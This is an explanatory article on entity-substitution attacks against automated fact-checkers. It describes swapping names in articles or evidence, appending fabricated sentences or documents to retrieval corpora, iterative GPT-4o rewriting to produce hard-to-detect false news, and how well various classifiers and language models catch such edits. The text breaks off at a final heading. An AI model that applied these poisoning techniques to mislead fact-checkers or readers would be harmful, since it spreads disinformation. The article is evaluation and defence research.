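# Entity-substitution attacks on fact-checking models: when a changed name leaves the verdict unchanged

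## What is an entity-substitution attack on a fact-checker?

An entity-substitution attack changes a name in an otherwise accurate text. In an invented example, a local news article correctly reports that Mayor Ana Costa reopened a port. Somebody then edits the article to credit Mayor Lena Hartwick, who does not exist, and leaves the port, the date and the grammar unchanged. Anyone from the town would spot the error at once, but a fact-checking program may miss it.

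Fact-checking models take in a text and return a verdict on it. Some return the same verdict on the Hartwick version as on the Costa version, even though the two now differ in meaning. This failure is called undersensitivity. The opposite failure, oversensitivity, is when a verdict changes after an edit that should not have affected it. Hartwick and Costa are named entities, a term that covers particular people, places, organisations, dates and the like. Hartwick is a fictitious entity, made up for the edit.

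### How an automated fact-checker works

Checking a single claim can take a professional several hours or even days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). This is the main reason people want to automate the work. The usual design is a pipeline that starts with claim detection, which picks out the statements worth checking. It would pick out "Ana Costa reopened the port" but not "The port is beautiful", because no evidence could settle the second statement.

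Next the system retrieves evidence, the text it will check the claim against. As *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) describes, the system typically ranks documents by their relevance to the claim, then picks sentences from the best ones, limiting the number to save computation. Three of the systems that Du and colleagues studied found Wikipedia pages by looking up the names in the claim. An altered name can therefore mislead a system before it compares the claim with any evidence, if the system fails to retrieve the page that would have settled the matter.

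The system then gives a verdict. Guo and colleagues prefer the words "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" here, because in many cases the system never assesses whether the evidence itself is reliable. If a system retrieves the edited article and has to judge the claim "Lena Hartwick reopened the port", the right output is "supported", but a reader who takes this to mean the claim is true is misinformed.

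In the last stage, justification, the system explains its verdict. For years, systems did this by highlighting passages or giving a short summary. Some newer ones, such as the one in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), generate whole fact-checking articles like those a professional might publish.

### The three labels of FEVER

Much of the research on verdicts uses one benchmark, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) introduced in *FEVER* (the name stands for Fact Extraction and VERification). It consists of 185,445 short claims, each of which human annotators checked against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. Every claim carries one of three labels:

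- **Supported**: the evidence sentences, taken by themselves, give strong reason to believe the claim.
- **Refuted**: they give stronger reason to believe that the claim is false.
- **Not enough information**: nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim, because it is too general or too specific.

For the first two labels, the annotators also had to record the sentences that justified their choice. Some claims need more than one sentence. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs one sentence locating the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, about how populous the county is. The county's name links the two sentences, so changing it in either one removes the support for the claim.

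The difference between "refuted" and "not enough information" is not always obvious. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" alongside a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. They told annotators to choose "not enough information" because a person can hold two citizenships and the sentence does not rule out a Canadian one. They also told annotators not to use their own knowledge.

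Entity substitution was part of FEVER from the start. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences, then altered those claims in several prescribed ways, including negation, paraphrase, and replacing an entity with a similar or dissimilar one. They altered only the claims and left the evidence as ordinary Wikipedia text. The training data therefore contains many claims with wrong names, but no evidence with wrong names that someone planted deliberately.

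### Three kinds of system

"Fact-checker" covers programs that work in quite different ways, and the same edit can mean different things to them.

An article classifier labels a whole article real or fake from its text alone. It consults no evidence, so it cannot look up who the mayor is. It relies on the article's wording and on associations between words and labels that it picked up in training. Strictly speaking, this may not be fact-checking. Guo and colleagues separate fake-news detection from fact-checking, partly because fake-news detection also sorts articles by properties unrelated to truth, such as whether they are satire. They add that relying on surface patterns fails against well-presented misinformation. Still, people have offered classification as a way to automate fact-checking. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers need from automated tools,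 cites a content analysis which found that only 31% of research papers with that stated aim included a method for retrieving evidence.

A trained verifier compares a claim with evidence and returns one of the FEVER labels or a similar one. It learns this task from thousands of labelled pairs of claim and evidence. The original FEVER baseline was a simple verifier that matched words to find relevant sentences, then used a small neural network to compare them with the claim. Most later verifiers are pretrained language models, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, trained further on FEVER.

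The newest approach uses a general-purpose language model, of the sort that runs a chatbot. The model's prompt contains the claim, some retrieved passages and an instruction to return a verdict, and the model needs no special training. Some systems act as agents, breaking a claim into smaller claims and checking each one. The relevant difference from trained verifiers is how much these models have learned before they see any evidence. A model whose training data included a hundred articles on Ana Costa's port may tend to call the claim supported regardless of the retrieved passage. The verdict it would give from training alone is its prior, which may agree or conflict with the evidence. A verifier that starts from BERT has also learned something beforehand, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one.

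### The edits, and where they land

An attacker can tamper with the port article in a few ways. In this example, Pedro Lima is the previous mayor and, like Costa, a real person.

| Edit | What the article says afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | Mayor Ana Costa reopened the port. |
| Replace the name with another real one | Mayor Pedro Lima reopened the port. |
| Replace the name with a fictitious one | Mayor Lena Hartwick reopened the port. |
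| Add a sentence and keep the original | Mayor Ana Costa reopened the port. Mayor Lena Hartwick reopened the port. |

Lima and Hartwick are both the wrong name, but only Lima appears in other sources. A system might find pages about him, and a language model may well associate him with the town, the office and even the port. Hartwick's absence from other sources could reveal the edit, or it could mean that no source contradicts it.

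Adding a false sentence leaves the original statement in the article, whereas after a replacement the article no longer credits Costa with anything. Du and colleagues generated such additions automatically. From the claim "Damon Albarn's debut album was released in 2011", one of their methods produced the sentence "Stefan Blur's debut album was released in 1822", which they appended to a relevant Wikipedia article. This sentence would fool hardly any human readers. Du and colleagues also ran a larger version of the attack, in which they added entire fabricated documents to the collection that the system searches.

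An attacker can make these edits in three places: the article that a classifier is judging, the evidence that a verifier consults, or the claim itself. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) counts 53 published attacks on evidence-based systems, of which 38 alter or invent claims, 13 alter or invent evidence, and two produce claim and evidence together. Several of the attacks on claims change names. One replaces "Harvard University" with "university" and another uses an obscure alias, both to stop the system from finding the right page.

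These attacks change the article or the evidence and leave the claim alone. Swapping the name in a claim usually just makes a new claim, and a checker can correctly give it a new verdict. When the name is swapped in the evidence, the user is still asking the same thing about Ana Costa and has no reason to suspect that anything is different. Liu and colleagues leave article classifiers out of their survey as a separate task, but the same text can be a target in both tasks. A classifier might judge the port article, and a verifier might later retrieve it as evidence.

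### Who could alter the evidence

Anyone can alter an article that a fact-checker will judge. The attacker needs a copy of the story, a website and one changed word, but no access to the classifier. Evidence seems safer because it comes from somewhere reputable, and most systems assume that it is. Guo and colleagues point out that the usual approach takes the trustworthiness of its source for granted, whether the source is Wikipedia or search engine results.

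Du and colleagues give two reasons to doubt it. First, many claims worth checking are about events so recent that the only evidence is reporting from the same week, which may repeat the same falsehood. Second, established sources are sometimes wrong too. The examples Du and colleagues give are all from Wikipedia, and some are stronger than others.

The Croatian Wikipedia is the most serious case. According to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in the Wikipedia community's newspaper, a group of nationalist administrators controlled that edition for about a decade. They inserted disinformation, played down war-crime convictions, and used sockpuppets (extra accounts one person runs under different names). Other editors normally revert bad edits, but here the people with the power to enforce reverts were making the bad edits, and the project had few editors to begin with.

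The medical-device case is weaker than Du and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that workers at a device company edited articles to favour treatments that used its product, citing The Atlantic's *The Covert World of People Trying to Edit Wikipedia—for Pay* (2015). But in the incident that opens the piece, James Heilman, a physician and volunteer editor, rejected the change. An unidentified user had proposed in January 2013 that Wikipedia call a certain back procedure "well documented and studied" instead of "controversial". The Atlantic reports that Heilman then searched for the username and traced it to an employee of Medtronic, which sells devices for the procedure.

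Their remaining example, hoaxes, comes closest to Lena Hartwick. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 articles that editors of the English Wikipedia had flagged and deleted as hoaxes, many of them about things that never existed. One described an Aboriginal Australian god called Jar'Edo Wens, who appeared in a nonfiction book before anyone noticed the hoax. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of the routine check on new pages, but about 1% lasted more than a year.

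That record is impressive, but it covers only whole articles that somebody eventually caught as hoaxes. Kumar and colleagues distinguish these from "hoax facts", which are false statements about real subjects in mostly correct pages. They did not count hoax facts because Wikipedia has no way to tag a single false statement. A swapped name is a hoax fact, and nobody knows how many hoax facts there are or how long they last.

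More recent evidence is mixed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed that a London public-relations firm had hired middlemen to doctor Wikipedia pages for its clients. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), researcher Alberto Fittarelli said that "small Wikipedia edits punch above their weight" because people hardly notice them. But when critics used the Bureau's findings to call Wikipedia corrupt, the Bureau replied in *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* that its investigation had shown how difficult such edits are to make.

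Difficult edits can still last long enough to matter. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists*, found nine accounts that made 163 edits to pages connected with competitive races in the ten weeks before the US midterm elections. One of them removed a description of an Arizona candidate as a moderate and added material linking the candidate to socialists. The new text stayed up in some form for two and a half weeks, during which the page had about 10,800 views and any fact-checker that retrieved it would have received the rewritten version.

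As far as the accounts show, none of these people was trying to fool a fact-checking program, and they mostly changed emphasis and wording rather than names. But automated readers are now targets too. Chatbots increasingly repeat what Wikipedia says, as Wilmot (2026) observes in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a Russian agency's leaked plans for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, meant to shape what both people and chatbots understand about politics. The plans don't show whether the sites would work. But an operator who owns a reference site can publish a false name there without getting it past Wikipedia's volunteers, and then only needs the site to turn up when a fact-checker searches the web.

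## When should a changed name change the verdict?

If a fact-checking model returns the same verdict after a claim is edited, it has made a mistake only if the correct verdict has changed. Software can count thousands of unchanged verdicts, but a person has to decide which verdicts are correct, and this is harder than it looks when the edit changes a name.

Let x be the original input and x′ the edited one. For an article classifier the input is the article. For a verifier it is the claim together with the evidence, so a swap in either one produces a new input. Let f(x) be the model's verdict and y(x) the correct one. Then:

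- **Undersensitivity** means that y(x′) ≠ y(x) but f(x′) = f(x).
- **Oversensitivity** means that y(x′) = y(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The distinction also applies outside fact-checking. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) studies the first failure in programs that answer questions about a passage. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines both failures for image classifiers, counting only inputs that the model originally got right. Suppose a classifier wrongly calls the accurate port article fake, and still calls it fake after the edit that credits Lena Hartwick. Without that condition, the formula counts this as undersensitivity, although the second verdict happens to be correct.

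The answer depends on y, which depends on both the text and what the system is supposed to do.

### Five edits to the port story

Suppose the evidence reads "Mayor Ana Costa reopened the port on Monday. Harbourmaster Rui Alves gave a speech." The claim is "Ana Costa reopened the port", and the verdict is "supported". The last row of the table instead uses a claim about Costa's training, which the original evidence also supported.

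| Edit | Claim | Evidence after the edit | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the decisive name in the evidence | Ana Costa reopened the port. | Mayor Lena Hartwick reopened the port on Monday. | Refuted or not enough information, depending on details |
| Swap an incidental name | Ana Costa reopened the port. | Mayor Ana Costa reopened the port on Monday. Harbourmaster Tom Varga gave a speech. | Supported |
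| Swap the name in both claim and evidence | Lena Hartwick reopened the port. | Mayor Lena Hartwick reopened the port on Monday. | Supported |
| Swap the decisive name, but let the verifier use what it already knows | Ana Costa reopened the port. | Mayor Lena Hartwick reopened the port on Monday. | Supported, if its knowledge is right |
| Swap the name so that the claim's subject disappears | Ana Costa trained as an engineer. | Lena Hartwick trained as an engineer. | Usually not enough information |

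Whether a changed name should change the verdict depends on the claim being checked. The name of the harbourmaster, Rui Alves, has no bearing on whether Costa reopened the port, so a verifier that changes its verdict on that claim when his name is changed is oversensitive. His name is decisive for the claim "Rui Alves gave a speech", however, and even Costa's name is incidental to the claim "A mayor reopened the port". An article classifier is not given a claim that determines which names matter. If an article names the wrong harbourmaster, one of its sentences is false, and whoever builds the test has to decide whether that makes the whole article fake.

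Adding irrelevant evidence should not change the verdict either. *ProoFVer* (2021), which presents a verifier based on logical proofs, introduces the Stability Error Rate, the percentage of claims for which additional evidence changes a "supported" or "refuted" verdict. By the definitions above, this measures oversensitivity, although the paper calls the fault "overstability". The measure counts every such change as an error, but a change may be reasonable if an added sentence contradicts the original evidence.

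When the attacker replaces Costa with Hartwick in both the claim and the evidence, the two still match, so "supported" is still correct even though Hartwick does not exist. A verifier that changes its answer was relying on Costa's name. The test can fail if the attacker misses even one mention of Costa, because the text then describes two people. The experimenter also has to give the verifier the evidence. A system that searches for its own evidence will find nothing about Hartwick, and "not enough information" is then a sensible answer.

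### What the verifier already knows

Now suppose the verifier is a language model that learned about Costa and the port in training. Given the Hartwick version, it still labels the Costa claim supported. Is that a mistake?

On FEVER, a model that still answers "supported" after the name in the passage is changed has made an error. Thorne and colleagues allowed their annotators common sense but no outside knowledge, so the correct label follows from the passage alone. For a newspaper that wants to know whether Costa really reopened the port, the same answer is correct, though ideally the system would add that the article names somebody else.

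Experimenters can settle this by stating in the instructions which question the model should answer. Even then, the verdict doesn't show how the model reached it. A model that detects Hartwick's name but overrides the article gives the same verdict as one that fails to detect the name, so some experiments on language models also measure rates of persistence and correction. The article can also be more reliable than the model's prior knowledge, as it would be if Hartwick were real and had taken office after the model's training ended.

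### Refuted, or not enough information?

Once the evidence credits Hartwick, it no longer supports the claim about Costa. Whether it refutes the claim is a separate matter.

Under the guidelines that Thorne and colleagues gave their annotators, a sentence about a different entity refutes a claim if "only one entity is permitted", as with a place of birth. If several answers can be true together, the sentence doesn't refute the claim. A page that calls someone an actor doesn't show that they were never a lawyer, and a list of someone's films may be incomplete.

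Reopening a port falls somewhere in between. Two people can reopen a port together, and a port can reopen more than once. Strictly, then, the evidence "Mayor Lena Hartwick reopened the port on Monday" doesn't rule out that Costa reopened it too, so the verdict is "not enough information". The same evidence does refute the more specific claim "Ana Costa, the mayor, reopened the port alone on Monday", provided that both texts are about the same port and the same Monday.

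That proviso has a history in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A verifier does much the same with a claim and its evidence. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) gives the example of two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same event, and are neutral otherwise. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth label, "ambiguous", for pairs where a reader cannot tell. One of its claims is that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and the evidence states that "he" made his directorial debut in 2009. The evidence contradicts the claim if "he" is Khan and is irrelevant otherwise. A careless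 name swap can create the same problem by changing a name in one sentence and leaving the pronouns in the next without a clear referent.

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the rule for evidence that is silent on a claim, in one of its prompts. Saeed and Razniewski had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, to check claims from samples of them against Wikipedia and other websites. Their prompt allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a positive statement that is logically incompatible with the claim, and it labels this principle a critical rule: "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." If the claim is that a school opened in 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, the claim is refuted. If the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes,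 the verdict is "insufficient", their term for not enough information.

In the engineer example, the sentence "Lena Hartwick trained as an engineer" doesn't mention Costa, and a town can have two engineers. The correct verdict therefore changes from "supported" to "not enough information". A verifier that answers "refuted" detects the change but gives the wrong verdict.

But evidence can refute a claim without mentioning its subject. In an example from Thorne and colleagues, a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". Likewise, "Lena Hartwick has been mayor without interruption since 2015" refutes "Ana Costa was mayor in 2020".

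The wording of Saeed and Razniewski's prompt is too broad for name swaps. It assigns "insufficient" whenever the evidence does not mention the claim's subject, which, taken literally, makes the verdict depend on grammar. The subject of "Ana Costa alone reopened the port on Monday" is Costa, and the altered evidence no longer mentions her, so the verdict would be "insufficient". If the claim were rephrased as "The port owes its reopening on Monday to Ana Costa alone", the subject would be the port, which the evidence does mention. The verdict would then be "refuted", with "wrong person credited", one of the prompt's own categories of error, as the reason. The problem should seldom arise in their project, because they look up evidence by the subject's name. For altered evidence, it is safer to ask only whether the claim and the evidence could both be true.

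Models mistake missing information for contradiction often enough for the distinction to matter. Saeed and Razniewski explain that without the rule, a naive judge would count too many claims as false. Even with it, 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts came with an explanation such as "does not mention", and their software changed those to "insufficient". A human expert who rechecked a sample based on Wikipedia agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" verdicts but only 81.8% of the "refuted" ones.

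Older models did much worse on a harder test. Chen and colleagues took claims from FEVER and from VitaminC, a collection built on Wikipedia revisions, and paired them with sentences from pages other than the correct one. They kept pairs that an existing model had classed as support or contradiction, and labelled 1,143 of them by hand. In 905 of these, the sentence had no bearing on the claim. A version of Google's T5 model that they trained on five datasets found 92% of the real contradictions, but only 16% of the pairs it called contradictions were correct. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a 2023 model that they gave eight worked examples, the figures were 59% and 37%. Because of how they selected the pairs, these figures are a poor guide to how common the error is in ordinary use, but they do show that an answer of "refuted" is weak evidence that a model has understood a swap.

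### Three ways to score a model

Once the correct labels are known, there are three common ways to score the results, and they can give very different impressions of the same model.

The label-flip rate is the share of edited inputs whose verdict differs from the original's (f(x′) ≠ f(x)). It requires no correct labels, which makes it easy to compute but also easy to misread. A good verifier should have a flip rate near 100% when the swaps are decisive and near zero when they are incidental.

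The average probability shift picks up movement too small to flip a verdict. Many models assign a probability to each label and output the most probable one. If p(x) is the probability of "real" for an article, the average shift over n pairs is

(1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ′)].

A classifier's score can drop from 0.97 to 0.60 without changing the verdict, while a much smaller drop from 0.51 to 0.49 flips it. Rises and falls can cancel out in the average shift, so an average of zero may mean that no edit changed the score, or that every edit did but in opposite directions.

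Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model labels both inputs correctly. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed the general version, in which a model gets credit for a group of near-identical inputs only if it labels all of them correctly. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) defines consistency as the share of groups that the model labels entirely correctly, which is the same as pair accuracy when each group has two inputs.

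In an invented example, a classifier reads 100 true articles and calls 90 of them real. Someone then swaps a decisive name in each article, so that all 100 should now count as fake. The classifier now calls four of those 90 fake, and it still calls the other ten fake.

| Verdict on the original | Real after the swap | Fake after the swap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Fake | 0 | 10 | 10 |

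Accuracy is 90% on the originals and 14% on the altered versions. But the classifier had also called the originals of ten of the 14 correctly labeled altered articles fake, so it changed its verdict on only four. The flip rate and the pair accuracy are therefore both 4%. Tossing a coin for each article would give a pair accuracy of about 25%. If all 200 articles were pooled into a single test set, the classifier would score 52%, about the same as guessing, and readers couldn't tell from that score that it gives both versions of an article the same verdict 96% of the time.

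The flip rate and the pair accuracy are equal here only because every flip was to the correct label. If three of the ten articles first labelled "fake" had flipped to "real", the flip rate would have risen to 7% while the pair accuracy stayed at 4%. The two measures can differ more with three labels, since a change from "supported" to "not enough information" counts as a flip even when the correct answer is "refuted". The flip rate also depends on which articles are counted, and would be 4.4% among the 90 that the classifier first got right.

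### Did the swap really change the answer?

All of this assumes that each swap changed or preserved the correct label as the experimenter intended. Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write label-changing edits by hand, because a program generally can't tell whether an edit has changed the answer unless it can already do the task. They found the workload manageable, with one person able to produce roughly 1,000 examples in about a week for many benchmarks.

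Name swaps can also go wrong, even though software can find a name and insert another of the same type. Of 100 apparently successful name swaps that Welbl and colleagues inspected, 84 were valid; in the rest, the answer was the same as before or the question no longer made sense. (The problem can be worse with images. In the automated attacks of Tramèr and colleagues, only 21% to 55% of the edits changed the label that people gave.) A new name might be an alias of the old one, or another sentence might still credit Costa. If the replacement is a real person, the new statement may happen to be true, as when an actor's name is replaced with that of a co-star in the same film. A fictitious name avoids this last problem, provided someone checks that it is fictitious.

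The original labels need checking too. When Thorne and colleagues reviewed 227 FEVER examples, they judged 91.2% correct. In most of the others, the label was right but the recorded evidence wasn't enough to justify it. Swapping a name in a sentence that never supported the claim doesn't change the correct verdict. FEVER's annotators also missed more than a quarter of the relevant sentences that expert annotators found with more time, so a system that searches Wikipedia itself may find an unaltered sentence that still supports the claim.

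Swaps that don't change the correct verdict distort the measured failure rate most when the model makes few errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 swaps are bad in this way. If a verifier wrongly keeps its verdict on 50 of the other 950 and correctly keeps it on all 50 bad ones, the test records 100 failures, but only half of them are the verifier's errors.

Human checkers don't always agree either on whether a text contradicts a claim or just doesn't address it. Chen and colleagues analysed data in which 100 people had labelled each pair of sentences, and found that votes split between "contradiction" and "neutral" more readily than between any other two labels. A test can avoid this problem by asking only whether the verdict moves away from "supported", which annotators can judge more reliably. However, a verifier that wrongly labels claims as refuted whenever the evidence doesn't address them will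 pass such a test.

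## Do models that judge an article by its text notice a swapped name?

A classifier that judges an article without outside evidence can detect a changed name only if the new name fits badly with the rest of the article or conflicts with something the model learned in training. In tests from 2019 and 2022, classifiers usually returned the same verdict after a name changed. Language models from late 2025 detect far more of the articles that mix true and false material, but the main test of them included no true articles, so part of the gain may come from labeling more articles fake, whether or not they are.

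### Fakebox and the Walmart article

The earliest of these tests targeted Fakebox, a commercial program that scores an article's headline, body text and web domain separately. It labels a text "biased" if it scores up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, "impartial" if it scores 0.6 or more, and "unsure" in between. Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, treated "impartial" as real and "biased" as fake. They took real articles that Fakebox had correctly rated impartial and edited them by hand.

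Zhou and colleagues took an article headlined "Is the GOP losing Walmart?" and replaced every "Walmart" in the body with "Apple". The score fell by 0.0073, less than a hundredth of the scale. In another test they exchanged subject and object, the kind of edit that turns a gangster shot by the police into a policeman shot by the gangster. The score did not change, which they attributed to the word counts staying the same. They also merged two unrelated articles, one about Walmart (score 0.7151) and one about local politics in Cleveland (0.7652). The jumbled result scored 0.8585, higher than either original.

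These examples are striking but few. Zhou and colleagues write that tampering with other articles didn't lower the score much either. They don't give the number of articles or the share that kept their label, so readers can't calculate a label-flip rate from the paper.

Fakebox was also a weak classifier. An earlier report had put its accuracy above 95%, but when Zhou and colleagues ran it on 6,335 unedited articles, it got 52.77% right, or 62.40% if the "unsure" cases are left out. It labelled only 1,159 of the 3,171 real articles impartial, and 1,477 of them biased. Almost a third of all the articles it labelled impartial were fake. The Walmart test therefore shows that this kind of failure happens in a commercial program, but gives little indication of how often.

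### Swapping politicians across parties

Flores and Hao (2022) ran a more systematic test in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, using classifiers they had trained themselves. They started from BERT, whose original training text included Wikipedia, and thought it might have learned enough about American politics to recognise a wrong name.

They trained one classifier on LIAR, a collection of politicians' short statements labeled with six grades of truthfulness, which they merged into "real" and "fake". They trained another on the Kaggle Fake-News dataset of headlines and articles from the 2016 US presidential election. On unedited test data, the LIAR classifier was right 57.5% of the time and the Kaggle classifier 98.8%.

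For the name test, Flores and Hao looked for true statements that mention a Democrat or a Republican and manually kept those that a random replacement name would make false. They then replaced each Democrat with a randomly chosen Republican and vice versa. In one example, they replaced Donald Trump with Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, as the person threatening to cancel Berkeley's federal funds. A model should therefore label every edited statement as fake.

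Two other tests help interpret the result. In one, a script inserted or removed "not", which should usually reverse the verdict. In the other, Flores and Hao deleted adverbs such as "totally" from fake statements, which should not change the verdict. The shifts below are average rises in the probability of "fake".

| Edit | Correct response | LIAR: labels flipped | LIAR: shift | Kaggle: labels flipped | Kaggle: shift |
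|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician replaced by one from the other party | Real becomes fake | 20.0% | 0.052 | 4.0% | 0.014 |
| Sentence negated | Verdict reverses | 15.5% | 0.021 | 0.3% | −0.0001 |
| Intensifying adverb removed | Stays fake | 0.0% | 0.027 | 0.9% | −0.008 |

Every original in the name test is true and every edited version is false, so a classifier gets both right only if it changes its verdict from "real" to "fake". Its pair accuracy therefore can't be higher than its flip rate. That limits pair accuracy to at most 20.0% for the LIAR classifier and 4.0% for the Kaggle one, both below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each version.

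The LIAR classifier's 20.0% flip rate is weak evidence of understanding, although it looks like the better of the two results. The classifier's accuracy of 57.5% is close to guessing, and it probably gives many statements a probability near one half, where even a shift of 0.052 can flip the label. Some flips may also have gone the wrong way, from "fake" to "real", on true statements that the classifier had initially misjudged. Flores and Hao do not separate the flips by direction or report the number of statements behind their percentages.

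The adverb test is slight evidence in the classifier's favour. Removing adverbs flipped none of its labels, so its verdict doesn't change after just any edit, and names evidently have some effect on it. But a classifier that had merely learned that statements mentioning certain politicians are often false would behave the same way. The test includes no name swaps that leave the statement true, which it would need to distinguish this pattern from knowledge of who said what.

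The Kaggle result is easier to interpret. The classifier was almost perfect on unedited articles, yet it kept its label in 96% of the name swaps. High accuracy on a collection like this may have little to do with facts. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines another popular collection, in which all 21,417 genuine articles come from a single newswire and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that recognised the newswire's style would label most of these articles correctly.

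Negation flipped even fewer labels than name swaps did, although "not" reverses the meaning of almost any sentence. This may be partly because the crude script sometimes failed to negate a sentence completely. The average shifts in that row are less informative than the flips, because the test mixed true and false statements, which should shift in opposite directions. Flores and Hao point out that their classifiers passed only the test in which the output should not have changed.

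### Training a classifier to look for swaps

Flores and Hao's classifiers were trained on ordinary articles and statements. A classifier might do better if it were also trained on articles with swapped names. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022) tried this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, in *Automatic Detection of Entity-Manipulated Text using Factual Knowledge*. They trained it on 5,000 news articles and tested it on 8,000 more. Half of the training articles were untouched, and the other half had up to one, two or three people, organisations or places replaced throughout.

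With one name replaced, RoBERTa distinguished edited articles from untouched ones 66% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With up to three replaced, its accuracy rose to between 79% and 84%, depending on how Jawahar and colleagues chose the new names. In articles with up to three replacements, the hardest to detect came from GPT-2, an early language model, which they prompted with the article up to the point where the old name first appeared. For instance, in a story about a startup's investors, GPT-2 replaced Relay Ventures with Samsung, which looks plausible beside the other technology companies on the list.

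This pattern suggests that RoBERTa was learning which names go together. That is useful against a careless attacker, but Jawahar and colleagues' results imply that it is much less useful against one who changes only a single name.

### Were these classifiers meant to check facts?

A defender of Fakebox could argue that the Walmart test is unfair. If the program's job is to judge whether an article is written like professional news, the Apple version should get the same score as the original because the writing is the same. Keeping the score would then not be undersensitivity. The labels "impartial" and "biased" fit this account better than "real" and "fake" would.

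Veritone's *Fakebox* (2023) describes the text check as assessing whether the content is written like real news, but it also states that the program "can successfully identify fake news" and recommends using it to warn people before they share questionable content. So the objection is right about how the check works, but Fakebox still fails at a use it advertises when someone shares the Apple article and gets no warning.

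People tend to write differently when they lie, which is why style classifiers had some success with human-written misinformation. But changing one word of a true article leaves its style almost intact. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested Grover, a detector of machine-written news, on small edits like this. They inverted statements in New York Times articles by adding and deleting "not" or "no", and trained Grover to pick out the altered articles. Its accuracy was 53% with two inverted statements and 65% with ten.

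Although Grover could not tell whether a sentence was true, it could detect machine-written text. It was 95% accurate at distinguishing articles written entirely by people from those in which a language model had written about 1% of the text and a person the rest.

People also had trouble without sources. In a related test, Schuster and colleagues had a language model answer questions about CNN articles, then asked two volunteers to sort the true answers from the false ones. The volunteer who worked from the text alone scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Grover scored 0.71, and the other volunteer, who could look things up, scored 0.84. These scores are rough, since the test had one person in each condition and about 100 examples, but the gap suggests that the first volunteer and Grover did worse because they lacked outside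 information.

### Language models and last week's news

The objection does not apply to general-purpose language models, because the tester can instruct them to judge whether an article is true. But unless someone gives them evidence, they have no information about events after their training data ends.

Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, built a test around this gap. They collected 431 short NBC News stories from the first half of March 2024, later than the training data of every model they tested. They then had GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, turn each story into a false one over several rounds:

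1. GPT-4o wrote eight versions of the story with "believable factual errors".
2. A separate GPT-4o prompt discarded versions that did not contradict the original, and a limit on the amount of editing removed those that strayed too far from it.
3. A GPT-4o detector with access to related news picked the most plausible version and listed what still looked suspicious.
4. The generator used that list to write the next round.

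After six rounds and a check by hand, 402 pairs of true and false stories remained. Common edits included changing names, places and dates, and inventing events and details.

One story reported a low turnout in Iran's first parliamentary election since the 2022 protests over the death of Mahsa Amini. In the first round, the generator replaced Iran with Saudi Arabia. The detector rated the story 2.06 out of 10 for plausibility, citing Saudi Arabia's lack of an elected parliament. By the fifth round, the story was set in Iran again, but the generator had moved the election from Friday to Saturday, and the protests now followed a building collapse in Abadan. That version scored 9.17. The country swap was the larger falsehood, but it was easier to catch because it contradicted well-known facts.

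That detector could consult other news. Chen, Huang and Dhingra asked five models to rate each story's plausibility from the text alone. They report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen true story gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 58.5% on the first round of rewrites and 48.8% on the last. The best of the five, Meta's Llama 3.1, fell from 60.5% to 54.0%. With Google results in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the first round and 86.1% on the last.

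Without search results, the models were already near chance after one round of rewriting, so later rounds could lower their accuracy little further. They did poorly mostly because they lacked the relevant knowledge. A well-informed person who had seen no news since the previous autumn couldn't say whether Iran voted on a Friday or a Saturday either. The models also rated some true stories as implausible, including one about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign. GPT-4o scored 85.4% without search on an older set of manipulated news, much of which it may have seen in training, though those fakes had been through only one round of rewriting. The study doesn't report results for name changes separately, so it can't show whether they are harder to catch than invented events.

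### Articles that are mostly true

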